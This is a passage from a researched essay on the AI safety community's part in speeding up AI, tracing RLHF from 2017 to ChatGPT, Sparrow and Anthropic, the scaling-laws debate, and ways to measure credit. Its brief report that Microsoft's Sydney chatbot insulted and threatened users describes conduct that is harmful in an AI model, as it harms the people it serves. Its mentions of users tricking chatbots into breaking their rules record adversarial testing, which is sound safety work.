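Christiano wanted to apply the method to language immediately. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him build a prototype on an older kind of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was more convinced that language was the right place to test alignment ideas, and in 2018 he started a larger team to do it. Christiano had hoped to finish in the first half of 2018, but the paper came out in September 2019. By his own account, he had been about 2.5 times too optimistic.

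In that paper, Daniel Ziegler, Irving and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). About 5,000 human comparisons of its outputs were enough to change the style of its writing. For summarising, they used 60,000 comparisons, and the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article being summarised.

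Other groups had similar ideas. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues in Heidelberg used human ratings to improve machine translation in 2018, and Florian Böhm and colleagues in Darmstadt published a summariser trained on human ratings in the same month as OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's advantage was its much larger models and its labelling budget, more than having the idea first.

A year later the OpenAI team had a much better summariser. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. Christiano thought the result was polished enough to use in products. Some of the team began working on that, and Ryan Lowe later led the effort, which became InstructGPT.

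Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. In a podcast interview that December, Filan (2021) introduced him as the former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. OpenAI was therefore calling this work alignment before InstructGPT became a product, so the label was not added later for marketing. But the work also served customers, whose requests supplied most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT.

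WebGPT, a web-browsing model, came from a different team, led by John Schulman, in December 2021. Its best version learned to imitate people using a browser, then wrote many answers to each question, and a reward model picked the best, with no reinforcement learning from feedback. Reviewers preferred these answers to human-written ones 56% of the time. Schulman argued that WebGPT was an alignment project, but a commenter on *What just happened?* who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered arguing at the time that this was "obviously not a good theory of impact".

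OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and described it as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. It said it had used the same methods but changed the data, with trainers now writing whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. This statement is strong evidence that ChatGPT descended from InstructGPT. The link to WebGPT is less certain. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and he quotes an unnamed researcher from around that team who called it "WebGPT minus the Web". His account is plausible, since Schulman was a leader on both projects, but it is second-hand.

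### Sparrow and Anthropic's assistants

RLHF reached the other two labs through people who had worked on it at OpenAI. DeepMind announced Irving's chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022. People chose between Sparrow's answers and tried to trick it into breaking one of 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. DeepMind trained one reward model on their choices and another on the rule-breaking. Demis Hassabis has said he expected the project to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy".

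DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public. Ngo says that Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Hassabis's comments support him, but neither has said which parts of it carried over. Google also had LaMDA, a chatbot that came from outside the safety community. Its developers used supervised training on crowdworkers' ratings and had the model filter its own candidate answers. Google showed LaMDA publicly in May 2021, and a version of it powered Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT.

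Anthropic's first paper, in December 2021, described a general assistant meant as a "laboratory for alignment". Most of its helpful behaviour came from a long prompt full of example conversations. Ngo objects that Anthropic was building an assistant in order to have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer, and he finds it absurd to call building Claude's predecessor an attack on the alignment problem. Amanda Askell and her coauthors on the paper wanted a general assistant to study because earlier alignment researchers, without access to general and highly capable AI, could only work on narrow systems or on theory.

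Anthropic's RLHF paper followed in April 2022, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at standard tests of ability, while large models did as well as before or better. This is direct evidence from the safety community that, at commercially important sizes, the same training can make a model both better behaved and more capable.

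In December 2022 Anthropic replaced human judgements about harmful answers with those of another AI, which worked from a written list of principles. Christiano, Irving and Leike had defended RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, such as Irving's debate. Ngo thinks that next step mostly never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. Christiano has in effect replied that debate and its relatives need the same parts as RLHF, above all a reward model learned from an expensive judge, so somebody had to build those parts first.

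| Link | Who did it | Stated purpose | Evidence of descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from preferences, 2017 | Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | Teach goals that are hard to write down | Strong: they named the outside work they built on |
| Human feedback on GPT-2, 2019 | Irving's team at OpenAI | Test alignment methods on language | Strong: same method, overlapping staff |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Leike and Lowe's alignment team, with product staff | Make GPT-3 do what users intend | Strong: same method and team |
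| WebGPT, 2021 | Schulman's team at OpenAI | More accurate answers | Strong for the reward model; the best version used no reinforcement learning |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI | A conversational assistant | Strong from InstructGPT, second-hand from WebGPT |
| Sparrow, 2022 | Irving's team at DeepMind | A more helpful and less harmful chatbot | Strong: same method, and Irving moved from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's assistants, 2021–22 | Former OpenAI staff | A test bed for alignment | Strong: same method, overlapping staff |

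Anthropic may also have shown some restraint. Amodei said in an interview that the company had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up a race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. One of his commenters thought that, if true, it was among the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, but wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake than Amodei.

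### Scaling language models

Safety researchers had a much smaller part in the ideas behind scaling. Eight Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, which Radford, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues then used to build GPT-1. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter who is apparently Christiano disagrees with people who credit alignment researchers with this whole line of work. The commenter calls the transformer's inventors normal language researchers and says Radford's work had "no relationship to alignment".

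The community's part was in the decision to make GPT-2 and especially GPT-3 so big, which Amodei led. Other companies were scaling up too.

| Model | Organisation | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.12 billion |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.34 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
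| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

In the year after GPT-2, companies with no particular ties to the safety community increased the size of the largest model about elevenfold. Within three months, GPT-3 was ten times larger again. At their earlier pace, one of the other companies would have reached GPT-3's size around February 2021, about nine months after OpenAI did. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only four data points, and Nvidia and Microsoft may have been reacting to GPT-2.

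The scaling laws paper of January 2020 gave the strategy a mathematical basis. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and colleagues found that a language model's error falls smoothly as computing power grows, roughly as

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

OpenAI's results implied that doubling the computing power cuts a model's error by only about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by 11%. These gains look small, but they were predictable over a huge range, which made expensive training runs much less risky. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, who were outside the safety community, had already reported in 2017 that errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell predictably as data grew. In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected part of OpenAI's result by showing that labs had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them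 on.

Ngo says that OpenAI's paper did a lot to alert academics to the possibility of AGI. In the original text of *What just happened?*, he also used it as an example of bad conduct. He contrasted outsiders who kept capability ideas to themselves with Amodei, who he said would not hold back even a paper that sped up AI so directly. Two commenters objected. One wrote that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and the other had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

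Ngo answered that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. He retracted the claim, though he still found it odd that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes and suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei. The retraction affects Ngo's judgement of Amodei's character, but not who wrote the paper or what effect it had.

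Ngo makes a similar correction in his notes on Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which names Amodei, Irving and Christiano as supporters of the aggressive scaling that set off the AI race. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. Ngo also rejects Karen Hao's view that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, arguing that computer chips were getting cheaper for everyone. So even Ngo, who argues that safety researchers played a "major" role, thinks others would have scaled up language models anyway.

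### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano published his retrospective on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He stood by his work on RLHF and denied that it had sped AI up much. He wrote that imitation learning works nearly as well and that other hacks can fix many obvious problems. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody else would have developed it. Much as he had in 2021, he argued that safety researchers are too few to account for much of AI progress, especially as they aren't trying to speed it up.

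In a footnote he added later, Christiano made wild guesses about his own effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He guessed that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

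Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF hardly mattered. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in AI investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT stood out because it was a conversational assistant, easy for anyone to use, and surprising to a public that hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 already was. He thought supervised training on good dialogues, instead of RLHF, would have had a very similar effect.

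Some of this disagreement was about scale. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano was happy to accept an increase of that size. He guessed releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's figure for RLHF alone would be much smaller than his one to four weeks, because he thought supervised training would have done nearly as well.

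Christiano also objected at first that effects this big, added up over every possible cause, would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He later conceded part of the point. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, so if AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each have a $10 billion effect (100 × 10² = 100²), even though those effects sum to more than $100 billion.

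Habryka also had doubts because no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but its founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow doesn't support Christiano's argument either, because Irving, who built it, came from the same OpenAI team. Since all three labs' systems go back to that team, having RLHF at several labs by 2022 is weak evidence that people outside the safety community were about to invent it. Outsiders did have supervised alternatives by then, including LaMDA and FLAN, a Google model trained to follow written instructions.

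### The InstructGPT result

Ngo thinks OpenAI's results make Christiano's arguments look very suspect. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it reported that its labellers preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Human feedback training seems important if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

How strongly the small InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 counts against Christiano depends on which GPT-3 lost. It was the plain model, with no training in following instructions. Ngo appears to have misread the paper, because he inserts a note into his quotation of the result saying that the losing model had been through supervised fine-tuning. A win over that model would refute Christiano almost directly, since he says supervised fine-tuning would have worked nearly as well. The paper's opening chart does include a supervised 175-billion-parameter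 model, but as the common opponent against which Ouyang and colleagues scored all the others. They did not claim that the small InstructGPT had beaten it.

Comparing models of the same size is more useful. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt about 71% of the time. The supervised model ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Most of InstructGPT's improvement over a raw model therefore didn't need reinforcement learning, but RLHF added a clear further improvement, so Christiano's "nearly as well" overstates how well imitation works.

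Ngo would have done better to cite the 2020 paper "Learning to summarize from human feedback", in which a small model trained on feedback beat a supervised model ten times its size. However, that result was for summarisation, a narrow task very different from general conversation.

Beth Barnes raised a different problem with the InstructGPT result, telling Ngo that it was probably overfitted because OpenAI had trained the model against its labellers. A model can win by learning tastes that its judges share with the people who trained it, whether or not it is more useful to anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues had checked for one version of this by having contractors who had produced none of the training data judge some responses. These contractors also strongly preferred the InstructGPT models. A reward model trained on some contractors' choices predicted those of other contractors 69.6% of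 the time, against 72.4% for the contractors it had learned from.

So the model was not just matching the preferences of particular individuals. Barnes's objection still has some force, because the new contractors came from the same suppliers and judged the same kind of prompt. Preferences also measure how much people like an answer, not how much the model knows or can do, so these results don't show that a 1.3-billion-parameter model was more capable than GPT-3 in general.

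Ngo first wrote that the caveat didn't change his point much. When a commenter pressed him, he said that a hundredfold gap would still be large if it shrank somewhat, then added that overfitting could plausibly bring the number "a long way down". He then made a narrower criticism, that Christiano had published a paper showing an enormous effect from RLHF and left it out of his analysis of RLHF's effects. That is a fair criticism of the retrospective, but it is little help in estimating how much RLHF sped up AI.

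### Two later comparisons

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on responses that human reviewers had rated highly, without reinforcement learning. A few days before ChatGPT, it released text-davinci-003, which did use reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano said he had seen direct comparisons between the two that showed real but modest gains. One user in the thread, however, had found the older model unimpressive in small versions of the Turing test, and noticed on ChatGPT's first day that ChatGPT was much better at dialogue.

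Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data between versions. The conclusion also depends on what RLHF means. Christiano has a decent case that ChatGPT could have done without it if the term covers only reinforcement learning against a reward model. But if it covers any training on people's judgements of a model's outputs, the supervised model, text-davinci-002, had it too, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without it. The broader meaning is closer to what the safety researchers set out to develop in 2017.

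Ngo and Habryka both point to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Ngo states as fact that Microsoft hadn't trained it with RLHF, but in the earlier discussion Habryka relied on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen. Christiano accepted the guess but thought that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. He said that it repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which had also been trained without RLHF, did not.

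Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. The chatbot is poor evidence about the average quality of a supervised model. But Gwern made a good point that tests on ordinary requests can miss the rare, awful outputs that determine whether a company will release a product. If RLHF mainly reduces those outputs, Christiano's "modest" gains in ordinary comparisons could understate its commercial value.

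The evidence supports a position between Christiano's and Ngo's. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT noticeably better and probably easier to release, and the safety community did most of the work of applying it to language models. But a chatbot made from the same pretrained model with only supervised fine-tuning would still have been impressive, and the community contributed less to pretraining.

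### Replies to Ngo's history

Ngo does not quantify "major" in his history, and one commenter thought this was a serious gap. The commenter argued that anyone accusing alignment researchers of doing more harm than good has to address the size of the harm, because the researchers never denied causing some acceleration but said the benefits outweighed it. Ngo replied that his main complaint is that people used weak arguments to justify work that drove "an enormous proportion" of total capabilities progress, and that nobody called them out. The proportion matters to that complaint too, but he doesn't estimate it.

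Another commenter did offer a limit, guessing that the whole community had brought AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most. That is hundreds of times Christiano's few days, but Christiano was estimating only his own effect over four years.

Much of the exchange concerned "overhangs", or reserves of unused potential. Altman had relied on this idea to argue that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer. Christiano had made a similar argument for RLHF, saying that without it people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because cheaper systems would leave more room for a sudden jump. Ngo thinks people in AI safety have used this sort of argument to support speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, until no bottleneck remains to slow progress later.

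A commenter defended a more careful version of the argument. Everyone accepts that work done now makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but it would arrive when the world has fewer chips. Progress from one level of ability to the next would then be slower, leaving more months to study nearly dangerous systems. The commenter admitted that impressive demonstrations also attract money for chips, which weakens the argument. ChatGPT did attract such money, so the argument looks worse for RLHF in hindsight than it did in 2017.

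A commenter reminded Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rarely admires the labs' alignment work, had praised one of OpenAI's early human feedback papers, which others identified as the 2020 paper on summarising. Yudkowsky liked it because the team had predicted that the method would break down if the model was optimised too hard for the reward, and had then measured when it did. Ngo said that this moved him a little from thinking RLHF had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet.

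The most substantial reply came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Marks acknowledged his obvious stake in the answer. He wrote that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices made things worse, he ought to change what he works on. He agreed that many of Ngo's examples of acceleration seemed right. But he defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds, arguing that a researcher who goes straight to debate can't tell whether debate is working or whether the results come entirely from the human ratings inside it.

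Marks wanted an equally careful account of the benefits, which he thought Ngo had assumed to be close to zero. He listed some ways in which current AI systems are better than they might have been: they could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it, and they are useful for tasks with no automatic check on the answer, including some safety research. He suspected that building AI from language models, and the safety work done on them, contributed a good deal to all of this. He also thought that progress on alignment almost inevitably makes AI easier to sell, since many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults.

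A commenter who had worked on *Safetywashing*, a paper from Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, reported that about half of the safety benchmarks the paper tested correlated with general ability, including those for how well models match human preferences. This fits Marks's claim that alignment and usefulness overlap, but it doesn't show that alignment work caused the gains in ability, because a more capable model would also do better at pleasing people.

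Ngo agreed that many things have gone better than expected, but put most of it down to luck. He declined to attempt the accounting Marks asked for because it would require judging what would otherwise have happened, which he doesn't think anyone can do reliably. If he is right, the costs are as hard to measure as the benefits.

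## Counting ideas through citations and lists of advances

RLHF and scaling, the safety community's best-known contributions, are a biased sample of the ideas behind current AI systems. A fair estimate of the community's share would require finding out where each of those ideas came from.

No published study appears to have used citations or lists of advances to estimate the AI safety community's share of the ideas behind AI progress. The closest work counts papers about AI safety, catalogues the innovations in modern models, or measures how much computing power each advance saves. This work was done to answer other questions, but someone could adapt each method to this one.

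### Counting papers about safety

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The model read each title and abstract and labelled the paper as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the total number of papers nearly tripled. Over the six years, 2,182 papers, or 3.1%, were classified as safety. Silva did the count to test whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that only eight of the safety papers mention race.

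Other ways of counting produce a much higher share. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked only at generative AI, which produces text or images, and counted safety and reliability together. Between January 2020 and March 2025, these topics made up 20% of company papers (255 of 1,272) and 14% of academic ones (438 of 3,140). The combined share is about 16%, five times Silva's. Most of the gap probably comes from the denominator, since the conferences also accept many papers unrelated to generative AI.

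Both counts sort papers by subject, regardless of who had the idea. The GPT-3 paper appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of Silva's ten conferences. A classifier would almost certainly file it under general machine learning, although Dario Amodei led the work. The scaling laws paper would be missing because OpenAI posted it online without presenting it at a conference. A student's paper on getting chatbots to break their rules adds to the safety total, even if the student has never worried about catastrophe.

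Sorting authors would come closer to measuring the community's share. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) started from 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total keywords, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and the rest mixed. Each author's score combined the scores of their papers.

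Someone could take the authors with high safety scores, find everything else they have written, and work out their share of all capabilities papers. This would count Amodei's work on GPT-3, but it would also count people who once helped with a safety paper and miss those who wrote about safety only on blogs and forums, where much of the community's early thinking appeared.

### Discounting research for relevance

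Papers and people differ in how much they contribute, so a count needs weights. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to supply them for a related question, which was how much academics outside the effective altruism movement contribute to AI safety. Its author counted researchers in neighbouring fields, then reduced the total because most of their work bears only loosely on the problem. In simplified form, the calculation is

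community's share = *E* ÷ (*E* + (1 − *d*) × *A*)

*E* is the number of safety researchers in the community, *A* is the number of academics in related fields, and *d* is the discount on the academics' work. One commenter thought the community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implied a discount much bigger than 80%. Another could not say whether researchers who don't have catastrophe in mind produce 10% less useful work or 98% less. For a hypothetical 100 people in the community and 1,000 academics, those two discounts give very different estimates of the community's share.

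| Discount on academics' work | Community's share of safety work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 96% | 71% |
| 98% | 83% |

There was little evidence for choosing a discount. The post listed nine academic contributions to safety over two decades, but added that two from the community in the previous year seemed more important. A critic replied that this did not fit the post's claim about how productive the two groups were. The author explained that the nine were just ones they had happened across, and that they had used headcounts because they were easy to get. They asked for a better measure of productivity, but nobody in the discussion supplied one.

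The same method can be used in reverse to estimate how much safety research contributes to AI progress. If the average safety paper advances AI as much as the average other paper, safety's share of progress in 2025 was the 6.4% that Silva found. If it advances AI half as much, the share is 3.3%, and if ten times as much, it is 41%. Ten times is not absurd for a group of papers that includes InstructGPT, but it is far too high for most of the other safety papers.

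Adding up discounted contributions also assumes that one can make up for another. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that progress on some parts of safety is worth little without progress on others. The same is true of capabilities, where a reward model trained on human judgements is no use without a language model to train.

### A genealogy of safety research

A genealogy of the safety field posted on LessWrong in July 2026 follows research directions instead of individual papers. Its compiler recorded 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including the founding of organisations, publications, grants and public statements, and linked them to 129 people and organisations. The compiler sorted the events into 18 directions, such as interpretability and AI control. A separate count covers preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that matched search terms for each direction.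 Counting each preprint once, the number about safety rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025.

The compiler found that research directions tend to grow, fade or get absorbed into ordinary machine learning. RLHF is the main example of absorption. Preprints on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, even though the last separate event for "reward modeling" in the genealogy dates from 2017. The compiler explains that people stopped discussing RLHF as safety work because it had succeeded and become a standard way to train commercial models.

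The more useful a safety idea is to AI companies, the sooner people stop labelling it as safety. This is a serious problem for any count based on subject, because a count of current safety papers will tend to leave out the community's most important contributions to capabilities.

The genealogy contains little direct information about those contributions. The compiler grouped the directions into four families, one of which is capabilities, but that family mainly provides background, such as the founding of DeepMind in 2010. The compiler also kept one capabilities grant, probably Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI, separate from the safety directions. The data doesn't show which advances in AI came out of which safety direction. Adding those links would be the obvious next step.

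The compiler acknowledged that the number of events in a year partly reflects how hard they looked, that recent years got more attention, and that the preprint counts depend heavily on the wording of the searches. Dropping "interpretability" from one search cut its results severalfold, because the word had brought in many general machine learning papers.

### Tracing citations back from deployed models

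Another approach starts with a model that people use. The researcher lists its techniques, finds the paper that introduced each one, and follows the references back, passing some of the credit to earlier work at every step. Whether an idea counts as the safety community's would then depend on who wrote the papers, so ideas the wider field has absorbed, such as RLHF, would still count.

The difficulty is deciding how much credit to pass on. InstructGPT is the last in a fairly clean chain of four papers by safety researchers, which began in 2017 and built on earlier work by outsiders. Suppose each paper passes a fraction *f* of its credit to the one before it. The four papers by safety researchers then keep

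1 − *f*⁴

of the total. If each paper passes on half its credit, the community gets 94%. If each passes on nine tenths, it gets 34%. Nothing in the papers shows which fraction is right, and this chain leaves out the other things InstructGPT needed, above all GPT-3 itself.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is the closest thing to a published starting list. It catalogues innovations in open frontier models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and estimates how much computation and hardware it took to develop each one. The goal was to see how many of these innovations researchers could still have developed if governments had capped their access to computing power. The innovations include better training efficiency, better use of hardware and the ability to handle longer documents. If the catalogue also recorded who came up with each innovation,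 it could support an estimate of the community's share.

That estimate would still be incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the community has been most influential, keep the details of their best models secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size or how the company had trained it. Authors also choose what to cite, and they often stop citing an idea once everyone in the field knows it.

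### How much computing power each advance saves

If a new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the computation, it counts as a factor of 4. Factors from different advances roughly multiply, so a factor of 4 and a factor of 3 together cut the computation to about a twelfth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that better algorithms made training about three times more efficient each year.

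In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which advances made language models more efficient to train. An earlier estimate put the improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times, or about 2.5 times a year. The team trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but testing the changes together gave only 7.9.

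The team also compared transformers with the LSTM, the older design they replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of about 8 at an easy standard of performance to 29 at a harder one and about 77 at the computing budgets typical of 2017. The team extrapolated a factor of 352 at 2023 budgets. DeepMind's 2022 correction to OpenAI's scaling laws, usually called Chinchilla after the model that demonstrated it, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, all the advances the team could identify came to a factor of 3,360.

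Because the factors multiply, the natural way to share out credit is by their logarithms:

share = (sum of log factors for the community's advances) ÷ (sum of log factors for all advances)

On this measure, the transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Researchers outside the safety community produced both, so the community's share of those gains is at most 12%. Even if safety researchers produced all the rest of the 22,000-fold gain, including the part nobody has explained, their share would be 28%.

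These limits are shaky. The largest model in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. According to one critique the team cites, the 22,000 may be about ten times too high. The figure would then be about 2,200, less than the 3,360 the team says it can account for.

It is also unclear who deserves credit when an advance becomes more valuable at larger scale. The transformer's factor rose from about 77 to 352 as budgets grew, and that rise accounts for about a quarter of the logarithm of the larger factor. The quarter is approximate because the two figures are for slightly different transformers. Some of the credit for the rise arguably belongs to the people who decided to train much bigger models, including Amodei. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the growth of computing power may explain most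 of what looks like steady progress in algorithms. If they are right, crediting only the inventor of each method gives too little credit to the people who pushed for scale.

### Ten advances, counted several ways

The short list below illustrates how much the choice of weights can change the result. It is not a representative sample, and the tags in the third column are simplified judgements about where the version now in use came from.

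| Advance | Origin | Safety community? | Factor in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | No | 352 |
| Chinchilla scaling | DeepMind, 2022 | No | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model at a time | Google, 2017, from a 1991 idea | No | 2 |
| Adam, a training algorithm | Amsterdam and Toronto, 2014 | No | Up to 2 |
| Rotary position encoding, which tracks word order | Zhuiyi Technology, China, 2021 | No | About 1.7 |
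| Subword tokenisers, which split text into pieces | Edinburgh, 2015 | No | 1.68 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Google, 2022 | No | None |
| Scaling laws | OpenAI, 2020 | Yes | None |
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | Yes | None |
| Feedback from AI in place of people | Anthropic, 2022 | Yes | None |

The factors come from Gundlach and colleagues or from estimates they report, and the smaller ones are rough. They left the tokeniser estimate out of their own totals because they considered it too uncertain. The last four advances have no factor because the inventory measures only how efficiently a lab can pretrain a model, and RLHF, AI feedback and chain-of-thought prompting matter after pretraining.

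| Weighting | Community's share |
|---|---|
| Every advance counts equally | 30% |
| Log factors, with nothing for the last four | 0% |
| Log factors, with 2 assumed for each of the last four | 17% |
| The same, but with the transformer worth 8, as it was at the easy standard | 24% |
| Log factors, with 135 assumed for RLHF and 10 for each of the other three | 44% |

The factor of 135 is the ratio of GPT-3's size to that of the small InstructGPT model that OpenAI's labellers preferred, and it is a very generous measure of the computing power saved. The factors of 2 and 10 are guesses. The same ten advances with the same tags give a range from 0% to 44%, mostly because of disagreement about the value of work done after pretraining.

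Scaling laws fare worst under the inventory's own method. The 2020 paper advised labs on how to divide computing power between model size and data, and Chinchilla's factor of 3.7 reflects the computing power wasted by following that advice. Counted strictly, the paper would have a negative weight. But it may also have persuaded labs to spend far more on training than any efficiency gain saved them. The inventory would miss that effect, even if it was the paper's main one, because it counts only computing power saved.

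The equal-weight figure also depends on the tags. Treating RLHF and AI feedback as one advance gives two out of nine, or 22%. Not crediting the scaling laws to the safety community, on the grounds that most of their authors showed no safety motive until they joined Anthropic, gives two out of ten. Crediting chain-of-thought prompting to the safety-minded people who knew about it before Google published it would give four out of ten.

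### Ideas that spread without a paper

Citation counts and lists of advances miss people who had an idea and decided not to spread it, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. The pseudonymous researcher Janus was one of them. A commenter on *What just happened?* who had worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team said they had also pushed hard for EleutherAI, an open research collective, not to publicise the technique widely. The commenter was no longer sure this had made any difference and might not do it again.

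Jan Kulveit described a similar decision by his research group in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were held back by having nowhere to work things out, as people do with pen and paper, and why they would be weak at carrying out tasks on their own and how to fix that. These seemed to the group like easy ways to make AI more capable, so it wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks the group would probably have become larger, richer and better known if it had pursued the ideas. In fact, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since the start of 2026.

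The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, went further and kept its research secret by default because it worried about speeding up capabilities. All of these accounts come from the participants themselves, and outsiders have little way to check them.

A measure of inputs to AI progress rightly excludes ideas that people withheld, but this distorts the picture of who was capable of having them. It also makes the members who published look like the whole safety community, when some others were deliberately holding back their ideas.

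A company can still use work it doesn't publish. OpenAI reportedly held back the scaling laws paper for about six months, during which its staff knew the results and academics did not. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 safety papers by searching company websites and looking for first authors who worked at the companies, and acknowledged that this method misses unpublished research. The share of research it misses may be growing. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic said he now publishes less of his work. Some of the unpublished work is routine engineering specific to Anthropic's systems, and some would reveal company secrets. Some makes models more valuable commercially, so he would have to argue with colleagues to release it. A count of safety work's contributions to capabilities most needs to include this last kind.

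The counts also omit unpublished work by people outside the community, so secrecy could make the community's measured share either too high or too low. At Anthropic, where the community's presence is strongest, secrecy probably makes the measured share too low.

Other ideas spread through conversation. Geoffrey Irving brought his conviction about language models to DeepMind mainly by moving there. Ngo also credits Carl Shulman, an early researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, with ideas like those behind the practical approach to alignment that Amodei and Paul Christiano developed, but says Shulman didn't set them out publicly until much later. Anything his colleagues picked up from him in person would not show up in a citation count.

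Company policy can also hide researchers' motives. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, recalled that the company steered researchers away from discussing extinction risk in public. It suggested they call such talk science-fiction alarmism, then turn to uses of AI in areas such as health and climate. Relaxing the policy took months of internal lobbying. Classifying DeepMind's papers from those years by their stated motives would miss some researchers who were privately worried.

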